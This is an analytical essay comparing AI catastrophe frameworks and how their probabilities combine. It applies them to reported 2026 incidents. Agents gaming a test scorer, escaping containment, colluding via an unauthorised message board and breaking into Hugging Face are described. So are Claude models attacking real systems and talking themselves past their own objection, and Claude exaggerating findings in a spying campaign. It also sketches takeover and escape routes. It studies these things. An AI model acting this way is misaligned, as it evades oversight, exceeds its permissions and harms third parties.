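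The two speeds call for different remedies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that social institutions can do little once someone has released a system with the goal and the ability to disempower humanity immediately, but that they have much more influence over misuse and gradual decline. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor individual sectors and share their findings. These measures could also conflict. Central control might prevent a sudden takeover, but it could also give a few officials the power over AI that makes surveillance and permanent dictatorship easier.

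## Chains of premises compared with lists of risks

Kasirzadeh's slow collapse and Carlsmith's takeover are separate routes to the same kind of outcome, so an estimate of the total risk has to combine them. Routes combine differently from the premises inside Carlsmith's argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a conjunctive model as one in which disaster requires several conditions at once. The disaster can be no more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition.

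### How the probabilities combine

A chain of premises multiplies. For three premises the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

No premise's probability can exceed 1, so each added premise lowers the product of the probabilities or leaves it unchanged. If a critic shows that one premise is false, the product is zero, which rules out that route to catastrophe but not the others. For example, proof that nobody will have a reason to build APS systems by 2070 would defeat Carlsmith's argument, but it would not rule out Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the harm comes from ordinary systems.

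A low product is weak evidence about the total risk because the premises describe only one route to catastrophe. Similarly, an engineer who finds that a bridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing through rusted bolts hasn't shown that the bridge is safe if she hasn't checked the foundations. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound even for power-seeking catastrophes before 2070.

A list joins its entries with "or". For two routes:

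P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose there are four routes to existential catastrophe, with invented probabilities of 5% for misaligned power-seeking, 3% for misuse, 2% for structural collapse and 1% for mistakes. The total probability depends on how the routes overlap.

| How the routes are related | Total risk | Total if power-seeking turns out to be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 11% | 6% |
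| They are independent | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| The smaller ones happen only together with power-seeking | 5% | 0% |

The figure in the middle row comes from multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe by each route (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.894), which leaves a 10.6% chance of catastrophe. In the bottom row, misuse might lead to catastrophe only when a misaligned system has recruited the human culprit, and the other routes might depend on misalignment in the same way. A list usually has the advantage that refuting one entry leaves the others intact, but in the bottom row, refuting the largest entry removes them all.

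Adding up a list of risks can also count mixed scenarios more than once. In DeepMind's example, a misaligned system persuades somebody to steal its weights. If there is a 1% chance that such a plot causes a catastrophe, a forecaster could reasonably include that 1% in both the 5% for power-seeking and the 3% for misuse. The entries would still add up to 11%, but the real total would be 10%, assuming the routes don't otherwise overlap. The 2023 overview's story of a leaked system involves three of that paper's four sources of risk, so a forecaster could count it three times.

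Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over people and noted that they were not mutually exclusive. For example, an AI might gradually acquire a great deal of power and then find a way to make itself far more powerful. Adding the four probabilities would count that case twice. The overlap matters little when planning safeguards, but a forecaster has to assign each case to a single category, either one of the four or a new one for combinations.

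### What a list leaves to prove

Nothing in the worked example supports the 2% for structural collapse, and putting a risk on a list doesn't support any figure either. Critch and Tsimerman rightly call it "tautological" that preventing all five of their pathways is necessary for human survival, since the five cover every way AI could kill almost everyone. But this would be true whether each pathway had a one in a billion chance or a one in ten chance. They offer their stories as possibilities, mainly for people who hear warnings about AI and ask "But how?" Readers can get a good answer to that question from a story and still not know how worried to be.

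Each entry needs its own chain of premises to get a probability, and that chain has to end where Carlsmith's does, with irreversible harm to nearly everyone. The chain below is one example for Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The percentages are again invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| 1. AI does serious damage in several areas at once, such as public debate, employment and computer security | 60% |
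| 2. The damage builds up faster than people repair it, so society gets worse at recovering from shocks | 50% |
| 3. A shock then sets off a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided | 40% |
| 4. The collapse spreads to nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| **5. The survivors never recover (least supported)** | **5%** |
| 6. This destroys most of the value that the future could have had | 95% |

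Steps 4 and 5 together correspond to Carlsmith's fifth premise, and step 6 corresponds to his sixth. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives about 0.2%. A reader who changed only step 5 would have to raise it to about 44% to reach the 2% in the worked example.

Steps 1 to 4 have some evidence, or at least precedents in financial crises and Covid-19. Step 5 has almost none, and it needs a reason why people would fail to rebuild over the following centuries. Carlsmith can explain permanence, because AI systems that had taken power would keep working to hold it. In a general collapse, the power grids would be down, and presumably the AI systems too, so step 5 needs a different explanation. It could be exhausted farmland or a lasting tyranny that grows out of the disorder, though the tyranny would need its own chain of premises.

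If the outcome is only severe harm to most of the world's societies, the chain can stop at step 4, where the product is 4.8%, about 20 times the figure for existential catastrophe. Anyone who reads a list of societal-scale harms as a list of routes to extinction is implicitly assuming the last two steps.

### Lists inside a chain

The most useful idea in Sotala's work is that a step can itself have alternatives. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala 2018) starts from the standard story, in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala worried that concentrating on this story would make people miss other dangers. Concentrating on it also lets critics object, correctly, that the story has too many specific details to be likely.

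Sotala looked for alternatives to each detail of the AI takeover scenario. The AI doesn't have to escape, because its makers might release it for profit, on principle, out of desperation or because they believe it is safe. It could also gain control while officially confined. Sotala imagines an AI that only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so no manager will risk his job by ignoring it. The AI needn't be superintelligent at everything if it is good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulation. It might also move against people long before it was confident of winning, because an AI that expects a rival to act first may prefer a poor chance now to a worse one later.

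The argument becomes a chain in which each step is a short list of alternatives. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an AI has a 10% chance of escaping, a 30% chance of being let out and a 10% chance of taking charge from inside, with no overlap. The step "the AI becomes free to act" then has a probability of 50%, and a perfect method of confinement would remove only part of it. Proof that escape, the route shown in films, was impossible would lower the probability by a fifth, to 40%.

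Carlsmith had already stated his premises broadly enough to include most of these substitutes, so his total need not rise by the same proportion. Sotala's alternatives mostly explain why premises like these could be fairly probable, and adding them to the total would be another case of double counting.

Some of Sotala's alternatives also lead to a milder outcome. He defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, with ten million or more deaths. In one of his scenarios, many weak and badly aligned systems attack early to avoid being overtaken, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In that scenario, Carlsmith's fourth premise would be true but his fifth would be false. Sotala adds that such a disaster could weaken institutions and make cooperation harder, which would make the next failure worse. He may well be right,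 but this further step needs its own probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver divided the race into six stages, from an early free-for-all to the endgame, and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Six such chances multiply to 1 in 64. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance at 75%, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have given him 25%.

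In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the case to name a general error. He criticised the practice of listing stages that must all happen, giving each a modest probability and multiplying these together. He argued that because people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, adding stages can drive the apparent probability of almost anything towards zero.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. *Multiple stage fallacy* acknowledges this and places the more likely mistake in the last stages, which Silver should have judged on the assumption that Trump had already won the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong one has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages while a weak one has 10%. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying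 the three chances gives 12.5%. The real chance of passing all three is 36.5%, because passing one stage is good evidence of strength and raises the chance of passing the next to 82%, and then to 89%. Multiplying is the correct method, but the 12.5% figure comes from using 50% for the second and third stages instead of 82% and 89%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the objection to the six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He thought that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give any argument with n steps a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever it is about. That gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two, and Soares suspected that it came more from the form of the argument than from AI itself.

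He then tried it on himself. For a three-step version of the argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For all six steps he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He gave 100% to the second premise, about incentives, and to the sixth, so the two versions describe practically the same event. The eight-point gap is therefore a small instance of the bias in someone who was watching for it, though the figures are only one man's quick guesses.

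Soares responded with a chain of premises for survival. In this chain, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, technical alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers are competent and alert to the danger. Multiplying moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse these numbers, but used them to show that assigning moderate probabilities can make either survival or catastrophe look improbable, depending on which outcome is assumed to require several conditions.

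Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying probabilities is appropriate there. The skill is in dividing an argument into its natural steps, and he thought three were close to the minimum for this one: AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a hard problem, and people fail to solve it and die. If one underlying factor links several stages, it should become a premise. In Silver's case, that premise might have been "Trump is a really effective campaigner".

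Carlsmith doubted that any such factor linked the premises of his own argument, because how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. The best candidate he could find was that pessimists like Yudkowsky might be right about things in general. He was also unconvinced by the chain of premises for survival, which works only if all three conditions are necessary. People might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or solve an easy problem despite mediocre research. This objection is fair, but his own premises aren't strictly necessary for catastrophe either, though he thought the exceptions made little difference to his overall estimate.

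Carlsmith did partly accept Soares's criticism of premise 5. Soares thought that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably do far worse, so the smaller disaster was unlikely to happen without the larger one. Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising the premise to reflect a stronger connection between the two. This may partly explain why he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

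Breaking a question into steps still has advantages over guessing the answer directly. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, as another example of the fallacy. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up, so he had no motive to add extra stages. He found that listing the steps made him think about each one.

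### The shorter versions in Carlsmith's appendix

If the number of stages were driving the answer, a version with fewer stages should give a higher one. Carlsmith's appendix contains such a version, the one Soares used:

| Step in the shorter version | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| 2. Practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 35% |
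| 3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe | 20% |

The product of the three premises' probabilities is about 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from the six premises. It should be at least as high, because any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three. The shorter version also covers some futures that the longer one excludes, in which people build dangerous systems without a strong incentive. Carlsmith rounds both results to 5%, and the difference is much smaller than his uncertainty, so it hardly matters. But if Soares's objection were right, the shorter version should have given a higher probability, and it did not.

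The check is weaker than it looks because Carlsmith tried to make his probabilities consistent across the versions, so he knew the answer he had to match. He says the exercise probably does little to reduce framing effects, since he was used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give the long version to one group of forecasters and the short version to another. The superforecasters' probabilities for the premises multiplied to less than their overall estimate, which is slight evidence of the bias.

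The appendix also restates each version as an argument that things will go well. The short version gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible. If they are feasible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, there is still an 80% chance that no catastrophe of this kind follows. Together these give about a 95% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Carlsmith wanted to correct for readers who think it more respectable to put low probabilities on alarming claims. The exercise can't test Soares's objection, because each step is now another way to be safe. With even odds at every step, the chance of safety would be 7 in 8 with three steps and 63 in 64 with six.

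### Why long lists can look too dangerous

Lists of risks also bias judgment, usually in the other direction, because people tend to judge an event more probable when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky in which splitting death by murder into murder by a stranger and murder by an acquaintance raised its judged probability, even though both descriptions cover the same deaths. The researchers attributed this to availability, the tendency to judge an event by how easily instances of it come to mind.

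Tversky and Derek Koehler had included this kind of effect in support theory, their 1994 account of how people judge probabilities. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013) reports the typical finding that people's probabilities for the parts of an event add up to a larger total when the event is divided into more parts. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) notes an exception when there are only two possibilities and one of them must happen. People's estimates then add up to 100% on average, as they should.

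*Surprisingly Rational* traces both patterns to random errors in memory. A simple version of the idea shows how. Suppose people misremember each relevant case with probability d, whether it was an instance of the event or not. An event whose true probability is p then gets this average estimate:

estimate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d

With an error rate of 2% (invented, like the four routes), someone asked directly about the 11% total would say 12.6% on average. Someone asked about the four routes one at a time would give answers that add up to 18.6% on average. The errors raise the 5% route to 6.8%, but they almost triple the 1% route. They therefore inflate the total most when a list has many improbable entries. When there are only two possibilities, the errors cancel, which explains the exception.

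The formula illustrates the effect but doesn't predict its size for AI, because nobody has memories of past AI catastrophes to get wrong. Reluctance to assign very low probabilities can produce the same result. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes lists as the reverse of Silver's mistake. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 1%, the probability of at least one occurring is 9.6%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going below 3%, and so assigns 3% to each route, will get 26.3%.

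Unpacking can also lower an estimate. *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space II* (2016) also covers this effect, in which the detailed description seems less likely than the general one. This could happen with AI if a vaguely worried reader saw a list of outlandish disasters and stopped worrying. When a list does raise a reader's estimate, the new estimate may be better, because someone who had thought only about rebellious machines learns something by reading about engineered viruses.

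These two biases make it risky to compare a figure like Carlsmith's with a total for all AI dangers. If the estimate from the chain is too low and the one from the list is too high, the other routes will seem to add more risk than they do.

### Routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list the ways humanity might survive. Their argument for danger has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of the four "survival stories", one premise is false.

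| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Millions of systems at roughly human level might be dangerous without any further breakthrough |
| Cultural plateau | People ban the research | AI development is a race, and the whole world would have to agree to stop |
| Alignment | The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Scarce resources and people's attempts to control AI put the two sides in conflict |
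| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Safeguards have to keep up with more and more powerful systems |

Any one story is enough for survival, so destruction requires all four to fail. A list of ways to survive is therefore also a chain of premises for catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance of holding gets about a 66% chance of destruction, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 1 in 10,000. They write that this optimist rates the chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that figure is the ratio between the two estimates of destruction, and the estimates of survival differ by a factor of about three.

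Somebody in the middle, who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance, gets a 6.25% risk of destruction. This is 1 in 2⁴, the result of Soares's rule for four steps, and it could be too low for the same reason Silver's 2% was. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conflict between people and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. If alignment has failed, overseers face systems working against them, and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds looks generous. Lowering that chance to 20% raises the risk of destruction to 10%.

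The layers can also interfere with one another. In one scenario, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further research because nothing terrible has happened. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Better oversight has made the cultural plateau less likely. The authors suggest that researchers work on making sure accidents and near-accidents lead to bans on dangerous research. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may have a negligible effect on the chances of a ban.

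Cappelen and colleagues think the probability of destruction is at least 5%. An 80% chance of either kind of plateau leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful systems emerge, and a 75% chance that alignment or oversight then works brings the risk down to 5%. A lower figure requires more confidence in a plateau or in alignment or oversight. The number resembles Carlsmith's, but it covers a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070, includes terrorist use of AI, and counts the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive.

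Much of the risk comes from the length of the period. Suppose oversight has only a 0.1% chance of failing fatally in any decade (also an invented figure). Over 3,000 years, the risk is about 26%. Survival through oversight is then a chain with 300 links, one for each decade, much like the account of survival that Soares asked for. Cappelen and colleagues rely on the same point when they reply to their critic Rory Svarc that, over thousands of years, even nation states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

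Cappelen and colleagues also hope that their approach will shift the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to explain how humanity survives instead of only finding flaws in stories about its destruction. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to their paper, describes this as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could save it. This is a good way to expose lazy optimism, but the assumption needs evidence just as any survival story does, and the result depends on how many stories one thinks of. Cappelen and colleagues allow for a fifth category of "other survival stories", and a forecaster who gave it an even chance, like the other four, would halve the 6.25% probability of destruction.

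## The same cases sorted by each framework

To combine several routes to catastrophe into one estimate, forecasters have to agree which route an event belongs to, but the frameworks often classify the same event differently. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations, show where the frameworks differ. In one, OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. In another, Anthropic's agents initially believed they were in a simulation. In the third, an espionage campaign, the agents were doing what their users wanted. Three hypothetical cases cover dangers that the incidents don't illustrate.

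Four questions help separate the cases: whether the AI sought power, whether it knew that its developer didn't intend the act, who was accountable, and how competition contributed.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks and meant to keep them cut off from the internet and from one another. It also left off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They copied some private data and code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never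 intended to release.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

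The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, but within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. However, they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

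Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack when recruitment was at its peak. Their reasons for joining included getting information about the scorer or access to it (97 agents), solutions or records of earlier attempts (89), and login details or infrastructure that the group could share (66). The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to sort the reasons, and didn't check its work in detail. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are closer than they look, because OpenAI also says that most of the agents already had the right answer, and those agents would have had no reason to go on if they were only looking for the answer.

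Whether this was power-seeking depends on how strictly the term is defined. The agents hacked and escaped containment, as in Carlsmith's examples. Some also stopped working on their own tasks and collected whatever access might be, in OpenAI's words, "instrumentally useful to the collective". But individual agents gave little priority to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others, and one that was running out of time passed its notes to a successor. This is less reassuring in a group than it would be in a single system, because a group can keep what it has gained even if its members don't last. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and agents had built another by 8 July.

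The evidence about what the agents knew changed within a month. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues then found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. But in the transcripts they examined, the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

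OpenAI built the models and ran the test, so it was clearly accountable, and its staff had several chances to intervene. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the test, but OpenAI says they advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't realize how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July.

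Competition's role is harder to judge. OpenAI blames four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. None of these is about rivalry with other companies. Rivalry could still have affected how soon testing resumed, but METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's procedures, so it provides no evidence either way.

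### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. The search, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models had been asked to find hidden information by attacking a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

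The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, which it took as a sign that the situation was staged. An internal research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

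All three models gained unauthorised access, but they used it to pursue the task Anthropic had set. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the research model but is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that when a model knowingly continued, it did so because it took the real target to be part of the exercise, but the company describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and METR had not yet done a planned review when the company published its account.

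Anthropic and Irregular are both accountable. Either could have checked the internet connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran. The earliest breach happened in April, and nobody noticed until July, not even the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach. Anthropic doesn't mention commercial pressure as a cause. The only visible effect a rival had was helpful, since OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

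### The espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to try to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work.

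Claude gathered a great deal of access, but for its users rather than for itself. The users had misled it by saying that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Of those involved, the users were most clearly accountable. Anthropic supplied the model and closed their accounts once it had identified them.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. This gives some support to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that catastrophic misuse requires a system its users can rely on.

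Competition between states presumably motivated the spying. It also plays a part in Anthropic's reason for continuing to release such models, which is that defenders need the abilities attackers are using. This may well be true, but it gives both sides a reason to keep building more capable systems.

### Three hypothetical cases

**The leader.** A president loses an election and refuses to leave. She has had her government build AI systems to run the police, the payroll and the drones that guard the capital. Soldiers and officials might have refused to help her, but the systems obey, and nobody ever finds a way to remove her. The systems don't seek power for themselves, and they do exactly what their developer intends. She is accountable for the takeover. Rivalry with other countries might have helped her get the money for the systems, but the plan would work without that rivalry.

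**The handover.** Courts, ministries and banks start asking AI systems for advice. The advice is good, so over 30 years officials stop checking it, and then stop training people who could. Eventually nobody can take the work back. No system seeks power or goes against its developer's wishes, and nobody decides that AI should govern. The banks adopt it partly to keep up with one another. The courts have no competitors and adopt it because it is cheaper and faster.

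**The error.** An AI agent installs an update across a national telephone network. The network's records are wrong about half of the equipment, and the update disables that half. For three days most people can't call an ambulance. The agent was trying to do its job and couldn't have known the records were wrong, and it helps with the repairs. The company that runs the network is accountable for its records and for letting one agent update everything at once. It may have been cutting costs to keep up with a competitor, or it may have been careless.

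### Where each case goes

None of the three documented incidents came close to causing the harm the frameworks cover. The table therefore shows where each case would fall in each framework if a similar event did enough damage to count.

| Case | Carlsmith's six premises | Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources | Critch and Russell's tree | DeepMind's four areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Close to premise 4, except that it happened in a test | Rogue AIs; organisational risks | Wilful indifference, or worse than expected | Misalignment |
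| Anthropic's tests | Outside, except perhaps for Opus 4.7 | Organisational risks | Wilful indifference or worse than expected; diffusion of responsibility if the test environment counts as part of the technology | Misalignment for Opus 4.7; mistake for the research model; disputable for Mythos 5 |
| Espionage campaign | Outside | Malicious use | State weaponisation only if the spies count as creators | Misuse |
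| The leader | Outside | Malicious use | State weaponisation | None by definition, though permanent dictatorship is an example of structural risk |
| The handover | Outside unless the systems seek power | AI race, where competition drives it | Diffusion of responsibility | Structural risks |
| The error | Outside | Organisational risks | Worse than expected, if the creators foresaw no serious danger | Mistakes |

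The frameworks agree most about the Hugging Face intrusion. Carlsmith, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all cover an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. The tree's classification is less informative because it depends on what OpenAI expected.

The number of agents does make the attack resemble a structural risk in DeepMind's sense. One agent's refusal to take part made no noticeable difference, and changing any single participant would not have prevented the harm. Misalignment is still the better description because OpenAI controlled all the agents and could stop or retrain them together. If the agents had belonged to 50 companies, they could have sent the same messages and carried out the same attack, but the case would have fallen under structural risks in DeepMind's plan and diffusion of responsibility in the tree.

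The frameworks differ much more on Anthropic's tests. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, all six runs belong under organisational risks, mainly because two companies failed to check a connection and monitor their tests. DeepMind's definition separates the runs by model. The research model attacked a company without knowing it was real and stopped when it found out, so its behaviour counts as a mistake. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, which points to misalignment.

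Mythos 5 is the hardest case to classify. Part of its false belief came from Anthropic's instructions, and acting on bad information from outside is a mistake. But it also reached the right conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it, and DeepMind's definition can count harm from such a false belief as misalignment. An overseer reading its reasoning could have seen it raise the right objection and dismiss it, so the remedy for misalignment would have worked. On balance, misalignment is the better label. Carlsmith would probably disagree, because a system that wrongly believes it is in a legitimate exercise and tries to win has a faulty belief, not a faulty objective.

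These labels lead to different fixes. Somebody who blames the organisations will check internet connections and watch the tests as they run, while somebody who blames Mythos 5's reasoning will change its training. Anthropic plans to do both, which suggests that the label matters less to a developer with enough staff than to a regulator deciding what to require.

Some frameworks classify the leader's case differently depending on who built the systems, a detail that seems unimportant. Suppose an earlier government had built them for ordinary policing and this president took them over. The seizure of power would be the same, but her intentions would no longer affect where the case falls in the tree, because she did not create the systems. If their creators foresaw no serious danger, the case would move from "state weaponisation" to "worse than expected". In DeepMind's scheme, where the original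 case had no clear place, this version would be misuse because she would be a user acting against the developer's intent. Hendrycks and colleagues would classify both versions as malicious use.

### What each framework adds

Carlsmith's argument is no better than the other frameworks at labelling the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is much better at showing how far the intrusion was from a catastrophe. The agents had one of the abilities that he thinks could bring real power, and they used it in ways nobody intended. However, a single incident can't establish premise 3, which is about the difficulty of building safe systems. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. If that result holds up, it would count against premise 3, at least for this kind of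 misbehaviour.

Premise 4 also requires more than $1 trillion of damage, which did not occur. As for premise 5, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, so people did regain control of its systems. But many of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, had stopped a day earlier for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Others later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which the company didn't detect until 19 July. The containment succeeded, but it is weak evidence that people would contain a more determined system. None of the other frameworks includes these steps, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover the cases of the leader, the spies or the telephone network.

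Only Hendrycks and colleagues have a category for the way an organisation works, so their framework best describes Anthropic's tests. That category also covers what happened at OpenAI between the first sighting of the message board in May and the decision to resume testing in July, six weeks that somebody who classified the intrusion only as misalignment could miss. Their malicious use category fits the leader well, because it doesn't depend on who built the AI. They explain the handover least well. Competition accounts for the banks but not for the courts, where no rival or malicious person pushed anyone, no organisation had an accident and no system went rogue.

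The handover therefore comes closest to being a case that only Critch and Russell's tree describes well. DeepMind's structural risks also include it, but Shah and colleagues say little about what to do. Critch and Russell explain why nobody feels responsible and propose an institution to watch for the problem. Their tree does worst on the espionage campaign, for the same reason as with the terrorist's chatbot, except that the spies built an elaborate system of their own around Claude. If that system counts as a new technology, the campaign falls under state weaponisation instead.

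Only DeepMind's plan, of the four, has a separate category for the error on the telephone network. Hendrycks and colleagues group it with other accidents, which is accurate but gives no reason to ask what the agent knew. The tree could put the telephone agent, which meant no harm, in the same category as OpenAI's agents, because neither company wanted the result. DeepMind's plan would separate them. They need different remedies, since retraining the telephone agent to have better intentions would achieve nothing, and better records would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The plan still handles the leader's case worst.

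### Thresholds, purposes and real gaps

An empty cell in the table may mean that the case did too little damage to meet the framework's threshold, that the framework has a different purpose, or that it has a gap. One way to tell is to imagine that the case did far more damage. If the framework would then include it, only the threshold was keeping it out. If not, the next thing to check is whether the framework was meant to cover that kind of case.

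The Hugging Face intrusion falls short of Carlsmith's later premises mainly because it was too small. The telephone failure, which stopped emergency calls for three days, would clearly be a societal-scale harm for Critch and Russell, but it might not be severe enough for Shah and colleagues at DeepMind. A failure that lasted for months in many countries probably would be. Carlsmith's argument would not cover the telephone failure however much damage it did, because the agent's objectives were sound.

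The gap in scale also limits what the documented cases can show about catastrophe. They show that AI agents can break into real organisations and that some of what happened fits categories drawn up earlier, but not that a catastrophe is likely. In Anthropic's review, about 1 run in 23,500 led to a breach, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk elsewhere because it depends on how many of the runs had an open connection and a reason to use it. Both companies were deliberately testing offensive abilities without their usual safeguards. On the other hand, these are only the incidents that the companies noticed and chose to publish.

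OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot", Carlsmith's term for the early failures he expected, so its bearing on premise 4 depends on how people respond. OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed some of its training runs and promised stricter controls. A forecaster could therefore raise or lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe after a warning shot, depending on whether the behaviour or the response surprised them more.

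Purpose explains most of the "outside" entries in Carlsmith's column, since he deliberately left those dangers aside. It also explains why DeepMind has a category for the handover and the error but little in its technical plan to prevent either. A reader who saw only the list of four areas might think the plan covered them all.

The tree's trouble with spies is a real gap, because Critch and Russell meant it to cover every societal-scale harm from AI, and deliberate harm by a user is one of the most obvious kinds. Adding a question about whether someone other than the creators meant to cause harm would largely fix this, but it would make the tree more complicated.

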